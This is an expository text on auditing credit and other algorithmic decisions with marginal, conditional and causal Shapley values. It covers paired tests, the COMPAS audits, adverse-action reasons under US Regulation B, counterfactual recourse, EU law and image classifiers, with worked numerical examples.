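In a consent order with the credit reporting company Equifax, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) found that a coding error in 2022 had led the company to send inaccurate credit scores and credit attributes to lenders and others. The order, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, attributes the error to "test code" that Equifax had introduced into a live server running a scoring model. More than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors*. Thousands may have received worse credit offers as a result.

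A score that is 25 points too low can still be a valid score, so many of these records probably looked ordinary to the lenders' systems. Suppose a lender approves applicants with scores of 620 or more, and 400 of its 10,000 applicants have true scores between 620 and 644. A fault that subtracts 25 points lowers these 400 scores to between 595 and 619, and the lender refuses all 400 people. Checking that scores lie in the permitted range would not catch the error.

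Other faults produce records that contradict themselves, such as an applicant with no open accounts and an outstanding balance of £4,000. Off-manifold tests are most clearly justified here, because the deployed system may have to process such a record. The auditor can copy real records and insert a known fault into each, such as an amount in the wrong units, two swapped columns or a missing-value code that the system reads as a number. The test should run through the whole system, since an input check may stop the record before it reaches the model. For each kind of fault, the auditor then reports the share of records that the system flags and the share of decisions that change without a flag.

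### The paired test

A paired test measures how a model responds to a protected attribute such as sex or race. The auditor changes that attribute, holds everything else fixed and compares the outputs:

1. List every field that states the attribute, including indirect statements such as a title.
2. Draw a random sample of real cases from each group, and add a separate sample of cases near the decision threshold.
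3. Copy each case and change only the listed fields.
4. Run both versions through the same version of the system. Run some unchanged copies twice to measure any random variation in the output.
5. Subtract the outputs in a fixed direction, such as the score as a man minus the score as a woman, and count the decisions that change.

When an auditor copies records and changes one attribute, some of the copies may be impossible. For example, changing a pregnant woman's recorded sex to male creates a pregnant man, and any change in the model's output may then reflect the contradiction instead of the effect of sex. The auditor should report these pairs of original and copy separately.

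For a small example, take 100 men and 100 women who apply for a loan. Of these, 20 men and 60 women work part-time. The lender approves scores of 60 or more, and its model is

score = 70 − 4 × (woman) − 10 × (part-time)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false.

| Applicants | Number | Actual score | Score with sex changed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time men | 80 | 70 | 66 | Approved both times |
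| Part-time men | 20 | 60 | 56 | Approved, then refused |
| Full-time women | 40 | 66 | 70 | Approved both times |
| Part-time women | 60 | 56 | 60 | Refused, then approved |

Changing the sex field alters the decision for 80 of the 200 applicants. Each man loses 4 points when the auditor changes his sex and each woman gains 4, so the raw changes average zero. The last step therefore uses a fixed direction, the score as a man minus the score as a woman, which gives 4 for everyone.

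Mase and colleagues accept that asking whether a defendant would have received a lower score if his race had been different directly addresses the concern about fairness. They object that many other changes might also have altered the result. That is a good reason not to treat a paired test as a full account of a decision, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that the sex field changed 80 decisions. They also note that in a fairness audit every combination of values may be possible, even if some are unlikely. A paired test stays closer to real data than splicing does because it alters only the fields for one attribute.

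### What a null result leaves open

Suppose the lender replaces this model with one that doesn't use sex:

score = 70 − 12 × (part-time)

Full-time applicants now score 70 and part-time applicants score 58. The paired test gives a difference of zero for every applicant, and the marginal Shapley value of sex is also zero. But the lender approves 80 of the men and 40 of the women, because part-time work is a proxy for sex.

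Conditional Shapley values detect this. The average score is 65.2 overall and 62.8 among women. Learning that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected score by 2.4 if sex is considered first, but doesn't change it if the auditor already knows her working hours. Averaging the two orders gives sex a value of −1.2 for every woman and +1.2 for every man.

To judge whether the model is fair, the auditor needs data on repayments as well as scores. Part-time applicants may be less likely to repay, or the penalty may be larger than their repayment record justifies.

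A null result also covers only the cases tested. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs shows a change in the decision, the decision could still change in up to about 1 per cent of all cases, at 95 per cent confidence. The test can miss discrimination outside the model, for example if staff apply a stricter threshold to women after the model returns its score.

### Two audits of COMPAS

Outsiders cannot run a paired test on COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for criminal defendants, because its developer has not released the code. Researchers instead work from the Broward County records that the news organisation ProPublica collected. Two audits of these records made opposite choices about unrealistic data.

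Watson approximated the tool by training a random forest to predict its violent risk score from age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex. He then audited the forest, using marginal values because he wanted to know what the forest had learned.

Watson examined the 264 defendants whose predicted scores were in the top 5 per cent. About 94 per cent of them were Black, compared with 60 per cent of the full data set. Age and prior offences generally received the most credit, but race received some too. He then changed the comparison group to 356 people aged 33 or under who had at least one prior offence but a predicted score in the lower half. The gap between Black and White defendants in the credit given to race was significantly larger with this comparison group than with the full data set (t = 3.874, p < 0.001).

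The larger gap suggests that the forest's response to race depends on other features, such as age and prior record. If the forest just added a fixed amount for each race, changing the comparison group would shift the attributions for Black and White defendants equally, and the gap would stay the same. The evidence is weak because only about 16 of the 264 high-risk defendants were not Black, so any comparison between races within that group depends on very few people.

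Watson also reports that marginal, conditional and causal values looked fairly similar for the full comparison group. However, he computed the conditional values with Tree SHAP, which roughly followed the marginal values instead of the conditional ones in the drug survey by Frye and colleagues. The similarity between his marginal and conditional values is therefore not strong evidence that the choice made little difference.

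Watson imagines a 21-year-old Black defendant who must decide whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. Suing is worth 5 if the tool is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing is worth 0. If p is the probability of bias, the expected value of suing is 5p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 1/6. The defendant starts with p at 1/2, so he should sue before he sees an explanation. The attributions increase his confidence but don't change his decision. They would also be weak evidence in court, because race was an input to Watson's forest but not to COMPAS. The forest may use race as a substitute for information that COMPAS had and the public records lack.

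Mase and colleagues instead studied the tool's real scores for general reoffending and used only observed records. They counted a defendant as predicted to reoffend if the score fell in the top six of ten bands. Their method, Cohort Shapley, measures how much the average among similar defendants changes when the defendant's race becomes known. The table gives the average effect in percentage points.

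| Outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend | +6.7 | −10.1 |
| Rearrested within two years | +3.2 | −4.8 |
| Wrongly predicted to reoffend | +2.2 | −3.3 |

Race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White defendant. Its effect on the prediction was about twice its effect on actual rearrests, which produces the errors of opposite sign that Mase and colleagues emphasise. Race also affected predictions more for men than for women. When the researchers randomly reweighted the records 1,000 times, the average effects of race on the error remained clearly different from zero for both races.

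Part of the gap in errors may come from turning a graded score into a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose the tool correctly estimates that everyone in one group has a 55 per cent chance of rearrest and everyone in another has a 45 per cent chance. With a cut-off at 50 per cent, the first group counts as certain to be rearrested and the second as certain not to be. The cut-off therefore turns correct estimates into errors of −45 and +45 percentage points. An auditor should repeat the analysis with several cut-offs, or with the probability of rearrest that each score implies.

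Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair, partly because a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of the effects. They also cite Rudin and colleagues, who found that a model using age alone would produce the same racial differences in false positives and false negatives.

| | Watson | Mase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model under audit | A random forest that imitates the violent risk score | COMPAS itself, through its general risk scores |
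| Was race an input? | Yes | No |
| Data points | Real rows spliced together | Real rows only |
| What the result supports | The forest responds to the race field | The tool's predictions carry information about race |
| What it doesn't support | COMPAS uses race | A different entry for race would change a COMPAS score |

Both audits gave credit to race, but the credit means something different in each, so they don't confirm each other. If Watson could have run COMPAS itself, the marginal value of race would have been zero, because the tool doesn't take race as an input, while the cohort values would have stayed the same.

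### Why an audit needs both kinds of value

The census experiment by Frye and colleagues shows what an auditor can miss by looking only at marginal values. Their two networks agreed on 98.5 per cent of about 49,000 records and had similar conditional values, but the marginal value of sex fell to zero in the second network. Both networks were right for 85 per cent of the test cases, compared with about 76 per cent for always predicting the lower income. A paired test of the second network should also find almost no effect of sex, even though nearly everyone got the same prediction as from the first. Researchers have also made marginal attributions look harmless while a model's decisions stayed biased.

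Conditional values alone would mislead in another way, since they would hide the difference in how the two networks use the sex field. They also don't prove discrimination, because if sex helps to predict income in the census data, it would get conditional credit even in a perfectly accurate model. The networks' predictions also differ for about 1.5 per cent of the records, or roughly 700 people. If most of them were women, the modification could have changed the treatment of women noticeably. The auditor should therefore compare the shares of women and men whom each network predicts to be high earners.

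Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (a Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions). They argue that an explanation of a realistic case should not depend on what the model does off the manifold, so two models that differ only there should get similar explanations. The marginal values for the two census networks differ too much by this principle.

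They also want explanations to differ when two models reach similar predictions by different internal mechanisms, because one model may use a protected feature that the other doesn't. The two principles conflict when an auditor can see only inputs and outputs. Models A and B in the lender example use different income figures but give the same outputs for past applicants. Only an unrealistic input or the models' code can reveal which figure each one uses. A single explanation can't both exclude that evidence and show the difference, but an audit can report the two findings separately by giving marginal and conditional values side by side.

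| Marginal value of sex | Conditional value of sex | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | The audit found neither direct use nor a proxy in the cases it covered |
| Near zero | Large | The model hardly uses the sex field, but its outputs carry information about sex through other features |
| Large | Near zero | The model uses the field, but other features offset its effect, or the effect appears mainly on unrealistic inputs |
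| Large | Large | The model uses the field, and its outputs differ between the sexes on realistic cases |

These readings depend on averages that can hide opposite effects, so the auditor should look at the values for individual people as well.

### Auditing from records alone

A regulator or outside researcher may have only a log of past inputs and outputs. A common workaround is to train a substitute model on the log and explain the substitute instead, as Watson did for COMPAS. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) tested this workaround in *Rule of Thumb* by repeating an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup. They trained five substitutes, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72. SHAP explanations of The Markup's version put the most weight on whether Amazon owned the product's brand, followed by product reviews. A second random forest with the same accuracy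 gave the features different importances.

Amazon could answer such an audit by pointing to a substitute model with a more convenient explanation. Watson's forest has the same weakness when used as evidence about COMPAS, because an explanation of another forest that imitated the scores equally well might attribute more or less influence to race.

*Rule of Thumb* proposes a method that uses the logged outputs directly. With C(x) for the system's output, it fits the approximation

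C(x) ≈ F( G + sum of f_j(x_j) over the known features )

G is the starting estimate when no features are known, and f_j(x_j) is the average amount by which that estimate should change once someone learns feature j. F leaves the estimate unchanged for numerical outputs and keeps it between 0 and 1 for yes-or-no outputs. During training, the method hides random sets of features so the estimate is useful whichever features are known. The method never runs the system on a new input, and it can include attributes the system never received.

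On the Amazon data, the method also ranked Amazon's ownership of the brand first, and it gave weight to whether Amazon itself sold the product, which the substitutes had not revealed. Rawal and colleagues see this weight as a possible sign that Amazon favours its own sales. But the evidence is only that the feature helps to predict the ranking, possibly because it is correlated with delivery speed or something else that the ranking uses. The method also relies on its own fitted model, which adds up separate effects and can't represent a rule that applies only to a combination of features. An auditor should check how well this model predicts logged outputs it wasn't trained on.

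In another test, Rawal and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to select résumés for a job in information technology. Following an earlier study, they varied the names and political details on otherwise identical résumés, much as in a paired test. They added race, gender and political orientation to the list of features, and all three received negligible importance. Because this design breaks the usual links between race and other parts of a résumé, the result is evidence about the model's direct response. It does not show whether the model would disadvantage a group of real applicants through proxies such as the school they attended.

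Access rules may limit which audits a regulator can run. Rawal and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to a system's outputs on existing data, but doesn't always let them obtain predictions on new inputs. With only the existing outputs, a regulator can test whether decisions carry information about sex or race, but not how the system would respond to a changed sex field or a faulty record. The regulator could write the test inputs and have the developer run them, provided the regulator can confirm that the outputs came from the deployed system.

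## A credit decision worked through

A lender refuses a woman's loan application. Its model uses only income, and the score is the applicant's income measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The lender approves scores of −0.5 or more, and this applicant's score is −1. The lender also records an index of each applicant's neighbourhood wealth, standardised in the same way, but the model doesn't use it. Her index is −1.5. Across all applicants, income and the index have a correlation of 0.8.

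She may ask why the lender refused her, or what she could change to get the loan. An auditor may ask whether the score works against people from poor neighbourhoods. These questions need different calculations, even for a model this simple.

### Deriving the two explanations

The model is f = x₁, where x₁ is income and x₂ is the index. The average score is 0 and hers is −1, so any set of Shapley values for her must add up to −1. The marginal and conditional versions differ only when the index is known and income isn't.

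The marginal version then draws incomes from all applicants, whose average income is 0. The conditional version draws them only from applicants whose index is also −1.5. If the two features are jointly normal, the average income of those applicants is the correlation multiplied by the index, 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income | −1 | −1 |
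| index | 0 | −1.2 |
| both | −1 | −1 |

Each feature comes first in one order and second in the other. The marginal values are

income = ( (−1 − 0) + (−1 − 0) ) / 2 = −1

index = ( (0 − 0) + (−1 − (−1)) ) / 2 = 0

and the conditional values are

income = ( (−1 − 0) + (−1 − (−1.2)) ) / 2 = (−1 + 0.2) / 2 = −0.4

index = ( (−1.2 − 0) + (−1 − (−1)) ) / 2 = −0.6

The +0.2 appears because she earns slightly more than most people in neighbourhoods like hers.

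The marginal calculation does use unrealistic applicants. Half of the incomes it draws are above average, but only about 2 per cent of applicants with an index of −1.5 earn that much. This does no harm here, because the model ignores the neighbourhood index and returns the income. The two explanations differ because they use different criteria for assigning credit, not because the model extrapolates badly.

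### The reason for the refusal

If the lender used the conditional values to pick a single reason for its letter, it would name her neighbourhood. That reason would be false, because with the same income the lender would refuse her again even if she moved to the wealthiest district in the country. The letter would also not prompt her to check the income figure, where a typing error could have caused the refusal.

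With a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values for any applicant are x₁ − 0.4x₂ for income and 0.4x₂ for the index. Three people with the same income and the same score therefore get different explanations:

| Income | Index | Conditional value of income | Conditional value of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| −1 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |

She also couldn't tell from income's value whether the model uses income. If the lender switched to a model that uses only the index, her conditional value for income would still be −0.4, and the value for the index would be −1.1.

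In the United States, a letter that gave her neighbourhood as a reason would break the rules. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. In its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that a lender relying on a scoring system may name only factors the system scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear. It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

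A 2022 CFPB circular confirmed that lenders must give accurate reasons for decisions even when complex algorithms make them. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the duty remains because it comes from the Act, the regulation and the official interpretation.

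The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark. An invented scorecard with a pass mark of 60 shows how much this choice can matter.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, just above the pass mark |
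|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 22 |
| Share of credit limit used | 15 | 23 | 21 |
| Age of accounts | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 45 | 80 | 61 |

Compared with all applicants, she loses most on payment history (15 points) and age of accounts (12). Compared with people who barely passed, she loses most on age of accounts (8) and her use of credit (6), and payment history ranks last. A lender that gives two reasons could lawfully send either pair.

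Regulation B's methods compute marginal Shapley values. A scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, so a factor's marginal Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the comparison group's average. Changing the comparison group from all applicants to those near the pass mark changes only the reference distribution. The calculation doesn't require combining different applicants' values in one row, because the points for one factor don't depend on the others.

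Marginal values can also produce a false reason when the model is more complicated. If the model uses race only on realistic inputs, like those that Taufiq and colleagues tested, the marginal value for race can be zero, and a letter based on marginal values would leave out the real reason. A lender should therefore check each stated reason by improving that factor in the refused application and rerunning the model, and should re-examine the reason if the score doesn't change.

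### When two factors act together

Even after that check, it may be unclear which reasons to give. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. The procedure groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant can understand. It then compares the refused applicant with one approved profile, switching factors from the profile's values to the applicant's in every possible order. For each factor, it averages the resulting changes in the log odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. The notice lists the factors with the largest averages.

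Shanklin and colleagues use a credit example to compare the Shapley contributions with the effect of correcting one factor. In the example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the log odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log odds if only this factor improves |
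|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, but improving either of the other two factors would help her more. If the credit bureau had misreported her use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to dispute the entry.

Ranking factors by the effect of a single correction fails in a different case. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place. Neither factor would count as a reason, although together they caused the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to justify its ranking by the purpose of the notice, which includes helping people correct errors. In the table's example, a notice with four reasons would avoid the problem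 because it would name every factor.

The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a favourable approved profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature. There may be no real applicant with that combination. If the features include total debt, number of accounts and average debt per account, the 75th-percentile number of accounts times the 75th-percentile average debt will rarely equal the 75th-percentile total debt. The procedure also allows a profile close to the approval threshold, which Shanklin and colleagues prefer because the applicant wants to know how she fell short of approval, not how she differs from an excellent customer.

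### The neighbourhood index as a warning sign

The conditional value of −0.6 would be a false reason in the refusal letter, but an auditor can use it to find a real pattern in the lender's decisions, because applicants' scores are closely related to where they live. Among applicants with an index of −1.5, incomes average −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so only 12 per cent reach the threshold of −0.5, compared with more than 99 per cent of applicants with an index of +1.5.

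If neighbourhood wealth is closely related to race in this lender's area, the auditor should compare approval rates by race next. Neither the marginal value of zero nor a test that changes only the index would reveal that the score is related to neighbourhood wealth. But the auditor can find that relationship without Shapley values, since the score is income, and income has a correlation of 0.8 with the index.

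The value of −0.6 also doesn't show that the lender did anything wrong, since income may predict repayment equally well in rich and poor neighbourhoods. The auditor can check this by comparing the repayment records of people who have the same score but live in different neighbourhoods.

US regulators have recently narrowed what such a finding can mean in law. Regulation B used to refer to an "effects test", under which a neutral rule could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed this test. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives the rule's effective date as 21 July. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new official comment, which still forbids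 neutral criteria that act as proxies if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

A conditional Shapley value can't establish intention. To establish that, an investigator would look at why the lender chose its features and which alternatives it rejected. The rule may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over it on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

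### The LendingClub experiment

The applicant also asked what to change. Chen and colleagues support their preference for marginal values with an experiment on loans from LendingClub, a website that arranged loans between individuals. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default, and calculated marginal and conditional Shapley values for each applicant. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, up to ten features, recording the predicted log odds of default after each change.

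The predicted risk fell much further when the researchers followed the marginal ranking. The size of the fall varied widely between applicants. Those whose features were already close to average, or whose risk was already low, had little to gain.

Marginal values were bound to win this contest. A logistic regression calculates the log odds by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight β. A feature's marginal value is β_j(x_j − μ_j), where μ_j is its average. Setting the feature to its average changes the log odds by

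β_j μ_j − β_j x_j = −φ_j

Each marginal value therefore equals the fall that the experiment measures. On any data set, changing the features in order from the largest marginal value down gives the greatest possible fall after any number of changes. Chen and colleagues themselves use the formula to explain their result. The experiment shows how far the conditional ranking fell short on real loans, but it can't show that marginal values give better advice.

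Applicants may be unable to make the suggested changes. For example, age is one of the features, and a 25-year-old can't change their age to the average. Other changes could produce an unrealistic applicant, such as one with an average number of open accounts and no history of using them. The regression still predicts a lower risk for that applicant, and the change counts as a success in the experiment.

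A test of advice should let the other features respond to the change. For the woman with an income of −1 and an index of −1.5, the winner then depends on what causes what:

- Suppose people live where they can afford to. Moving to an average neighbourhood wouldn't change her income, so her score would stay at −1. Raising her income to the average would bring the score to 0. The marginal ranking, which puts income first, gives better advice.
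- Suppose instead that wealthier neighbourhoods raise people's incomes, perhaps through better jobs nearby, and that this explains the whole correlation. Moving from −1.5 to 0 would raise her income by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, for a score of +0.2. The conditional ranking, which puts the index first, now does better.

The lender's records look the same in both cases. Causal Shapley values would be −1 and 0 under the first assumption and −0.4 and −0.6 under the second, so they match whichever ranking gives the better advice, if the assumption is right. Neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain the whole correlation. Even so, the LendingClub experiment would have favoured marginal values in either case, because it holds every other feature fixed.

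### Borderline applicants in the German credit data

Watson studied advice for people who narrowly miss approval. Using a well-known set of German credit records, he trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, on seven features: age, gender, marital status, job, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The data set's documentation recommends treating a wrong approval as five times as costly as a wrong refusal, so he set the threshold for the predicted probability of success at 0.74. The model correctly classified 69 per cent of the good cases and 73 per cent of the bad ones.

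Watson concentrated on the 189 applicants with predictions from 0.70 up to 0.74, all of whom the model had rejected. Standard Shapley values compare each of them with the average prediction of 0.70, so each applicant's values add up to between 0 and 0.04 and explain why that applicant did slightly better than average. None of these rejected applicants would ask that question. Watson instead compared them with successful applicants, starting from the top quarter, who had predictions of at least 0.76.

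One of the 189, whom Watson calls Ruth, has a prediction of 0.73. She wants to buy a home quickly and would rather change the terms of the loan than wait to save more. He compared her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The values below are in log odds, and those for gender and marital status are zero.

| Feature | Ruth's value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 26 | −0.168 |
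| Loan duration | 26 months | −0.115 |
| Savings | 290 | +0.013 |
| Loan amount | 3,181 | +0.061 |
| Job | skill level 2 | +0.128 |

Her loan would run for about twice as long as the comparison group's average, and Watson suggests that she ask for a shorter one. Asking for a smaller loan looks less promising, because the amount slightly helped her application even though it is above the group's average.

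Watson also gives her preferences as numbers. Changing the loan is worth 2 to her if it works and −1 if it doesn't, while saving more is worth 1 or −2. The expected values are 3p − 1 for changing the loan and 3p − 2 for saving, where p is each option's own chance of success. Saving is better only if its chance of success is more than 33 percentage points higher, and the small positive value for savings gives no reason to expect that.

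The advice is plausible, but the attributions don't prove it would work. Ruth needs her log odds to rise by 0.05 to get from 0.73 to 0.74. Removing the −0.115 for duration would take her to about 0.75 if the effects added up, but they may not in a model with curved boundaries. The values in the table sum to −0.081, which implies an average prediction of about 0.746 for the comparison group. That is lower than the 0.76 Watson gives for the top quarter, so either the group was wider or the estimates are rough.

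The lender can settle this by running her application again with a term of 13 months. It should also check whether she could afford the loan, since halving the term roughly doubles the monthly repayment. The model has no income feature, so it could approve a loan that she would struggle to repay.

Age has the largest negative attribution for Ruth. Advice to her should leave it out, because she can't change it in time to buy the house. But if a US lender had scored her age, as the law allows in certain systems, and it was a principal reason for the refusal, the refusal notice would have to list it. A single ranked list of attributions would serve neither purpose well.

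### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A more direct form of advice describes an application that the lender would have approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced these counterfactual explanations in 2018. Watson defines one as the closest input with a different outcome:

x* = the input x′ that minimises d(x, x′), among inputs that get a different decision

Here d measures distance. For the woman with an income of −1, the closest approved application has an income of −0.5 and the same index of −1.5. The lender can tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been half a standard deviation higher. The explanation omits the index because changing it would add distance without affecting the decision. The altered application is also realistic, since 12 per cent of the applicants from neighbourhoods like hers earn at least that much.

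With more features, the closest approved input may not describe any real person. A search could return a 24-year-old with 20 years in her current job. It could also return a point far from the data, where the model extrapolates badly and happens to approve. The model would approve these inputs, and an auditor may want to know that, but an applicant can't act on them.

Watson also objects that distance is a poor measure of effort, because one person may find it easy to save money and another may find it easy to go back to college. He adds that measurement errors and the limits of the training data make it unwise to prefer a counterfactual just because it is marginally closer. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) generate a varied set of counterfactuals instead, but Watson doubts that an applicant can make sense of dozens of them. His own method uses Shapley values to summarise the differences between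 the applicant and a group of approved people. He draws the group from real records, which keeps it realistic but leaves few comparisons for unusual applicants.

Other researchers have tried to restrict the search to changes a person could make. Their field, algorithmic recourse, advises people on how to get a different decision from a model. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) developed a method for linear classifiers, and Poyiadzi and colleagues (2020) proposed FACE ("feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations").

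A change that is feasible on its own can still fail because of its side effects. Suppose a lender approves scores of 60 or more, and its model gives one point for each £1,000 of income and two points for each year in the current job. An applicant with four years in her job scores 55. The closest counterfactual tells her to earn £5,000 more. She finds a job that pays exactly that, but her years in the job go back to zero:

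new score = 55 + 5 − 8 = 52

She followed the advice and ended up further from approval. Watson says that Karimi and colleagues proved in 2021 that recommendations which ignore causes are guaranteed to work only if changing the recommended features doesn't affect other features. Here, moving jobs changes both her income and her time in the job. If her current employer gave her the same £5,000 as a pay rise, she would reach 60 and get the loan.

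The recommendation should therefore name an action, such as a pay rise or a new job, not just a new value for an input. The lender can then work out which other features the action would change, enter all the new values together and run the model. It should also look for real applicants with similar values. If it finds none, the model's prediction depends on extrapolation, and a promise of approval would be risky.

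### What European law asks for

The EU's Court of Justice has accepted something close to a counterfactual as a possible form of explanation. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles a person in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

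The statement that the woman with an income of −1 would have been approved with an income of −0.5 fits this description well. The conditional value of the neighbourhood index doesn't fit it, because the lender never applied the index to her. The judgment is less helpful for models with many correlated features, because it doesn't specify which changes to the data a lender should consider or whether they have to be realistic.

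The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. When a high-risk system plays a role in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 86 gives the person affected a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of that role and of the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already provides that right. The Act doesn't prescribe Shapley values or any other attribution method, so once its rules for these systems apply, a lender will still have to choose a method and defend it.

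### When equally accurate models disagree

A lender can explain its model correctly and still leave the applicant with a grievance, because another model might have approved her. Suppose repayment depends equally on income and on neighbourhood wealth. A model that reads only income and a model that reads only the index are then equally accurate. If each approves everyone with an above-average score, the share of applicants on whom they disagree is

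arccos(0.8) / π ≈ 20 per cent

One applicant in five would get the loan from one model and a refusal from the other.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who in 2022 called this problem a "crisis of justifiability". The paper proposes correcting the models' predictions to bring them closer together, starting with the pairs of models that disagree most and giving up some accuracy if necessary. Fewer people's loans would then depend on an arbitrary choice of model.

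But the two models can make the same decision for different reasons. With the original threshold of −0.5, both refuse the woman with an income of −1 and an index of −1.5, one because of her income and the other because of her neighbourhood. The order of the reasons can also change between models. Two of the models that Li trained on simulated credit scores ranked the two least important of the four features in opposite orders. A lender that gives only its top three reasons could therefore change a notice by retraining its model, even if the new model is just as accurate and makes the same decision. To answer a later complaint, the lender has to keep the version of the model that made the decision and the comparison group it used to choose the reasons.

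## Explaining image classifiers

All three reference distributions are harder to use for images than for credit data, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. An auditor can ask whether a 24-year-old could have spent 20 years in her job, but can't check a photograph's thousands of pixels one by one in the same way. Marginal values rely on mixing data points, and almost any mixture of two photographs lies off the manifold because neighbouring pixels depend so strongly on one another. Causal values need inputs that can be intervened on, but nobody can change just one pixel of a real scene, since switching on a lamp or moving a dog changes thousands at once. Watson therefore favours conditional values for images, but these require the joint distribution of the pixels, which is hard to estimate. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, an image of 28 by 28 pixels could take 2⁷⁸⁴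 forms, about 10²³⁶, and any data set covers only a tiny fraction of them.

### Spliced digits

Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional values for a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The marginal method splices together pixels from different digits.

Both sets of Shapley values add up to the same total for a given image. However, the conditional maps concentrate the credit on the pen strokes and a few key areas beside them, while the marginal maps spread weaker credit over the whole area where digits usually appear.

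The number of known pixels helps to explain the difference. In the marginal calculation, most of the credit came from steps at which nearly all the pixels were already known, so the method had spliced in very few. With more splicing, the network couldn't make sensible predictions. Shapley values give every stage of the revealing process equal weight, so much of the marginal calculation averages outputs for speckled shapes, which are little help in understanding how the network recognises a 3. The conditional calculation produced informative outputs with far fewer known pixels.

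A pixel that the network ignores can get credit in the conditional map because its neighbours matter, so the visible strokes don't prove that the map is right about the network. Better evidence comes from held-out digits, where the supervised estimator predicted the network's output from partial images much more accurately than splicing did. But this result shows only that the estimator is close to the conditional value function, and an engineer who wants to know how the network handles damaged scans needs a different value function.

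### Filling the gap left by a removed region

Most tools for explaining how a network classifies photographs hide a whole region instead of single pixels. They still have to fill the gap with something, and the fill is also a visual pattern. The drop in the score therefore combines the effect of removing the region's evidence with the effect of adding the fill.

Suppose a network recognises a dark dog standing on snow. The numbers below are invented falls in the log odds of "dog", based on the assumption that a patch disturbs the network more when it contrasts with its surroundings.

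| Hidden region | Evidence lost | Reaction to a black patch | Reaction to a white patch | Total, black | Total, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark fur | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Snow | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

For the same network, the snow looks more important than the dog when the patches are black, but the dog looks five times as important as the snow when they are white.

The values used to fill in removed pixels can also raise the score. Yeh and colleagues imagine a classifier that tends to label any image with many scattered black pixels as a dog. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the photograph, 0.6 for an all-black image and 0.1 for an all-grey one, the Shapley values add up to 0.3 with black as the reference and 0.8 with grey. The values computed with black therefore leave out most of the photograph's effect on the score.

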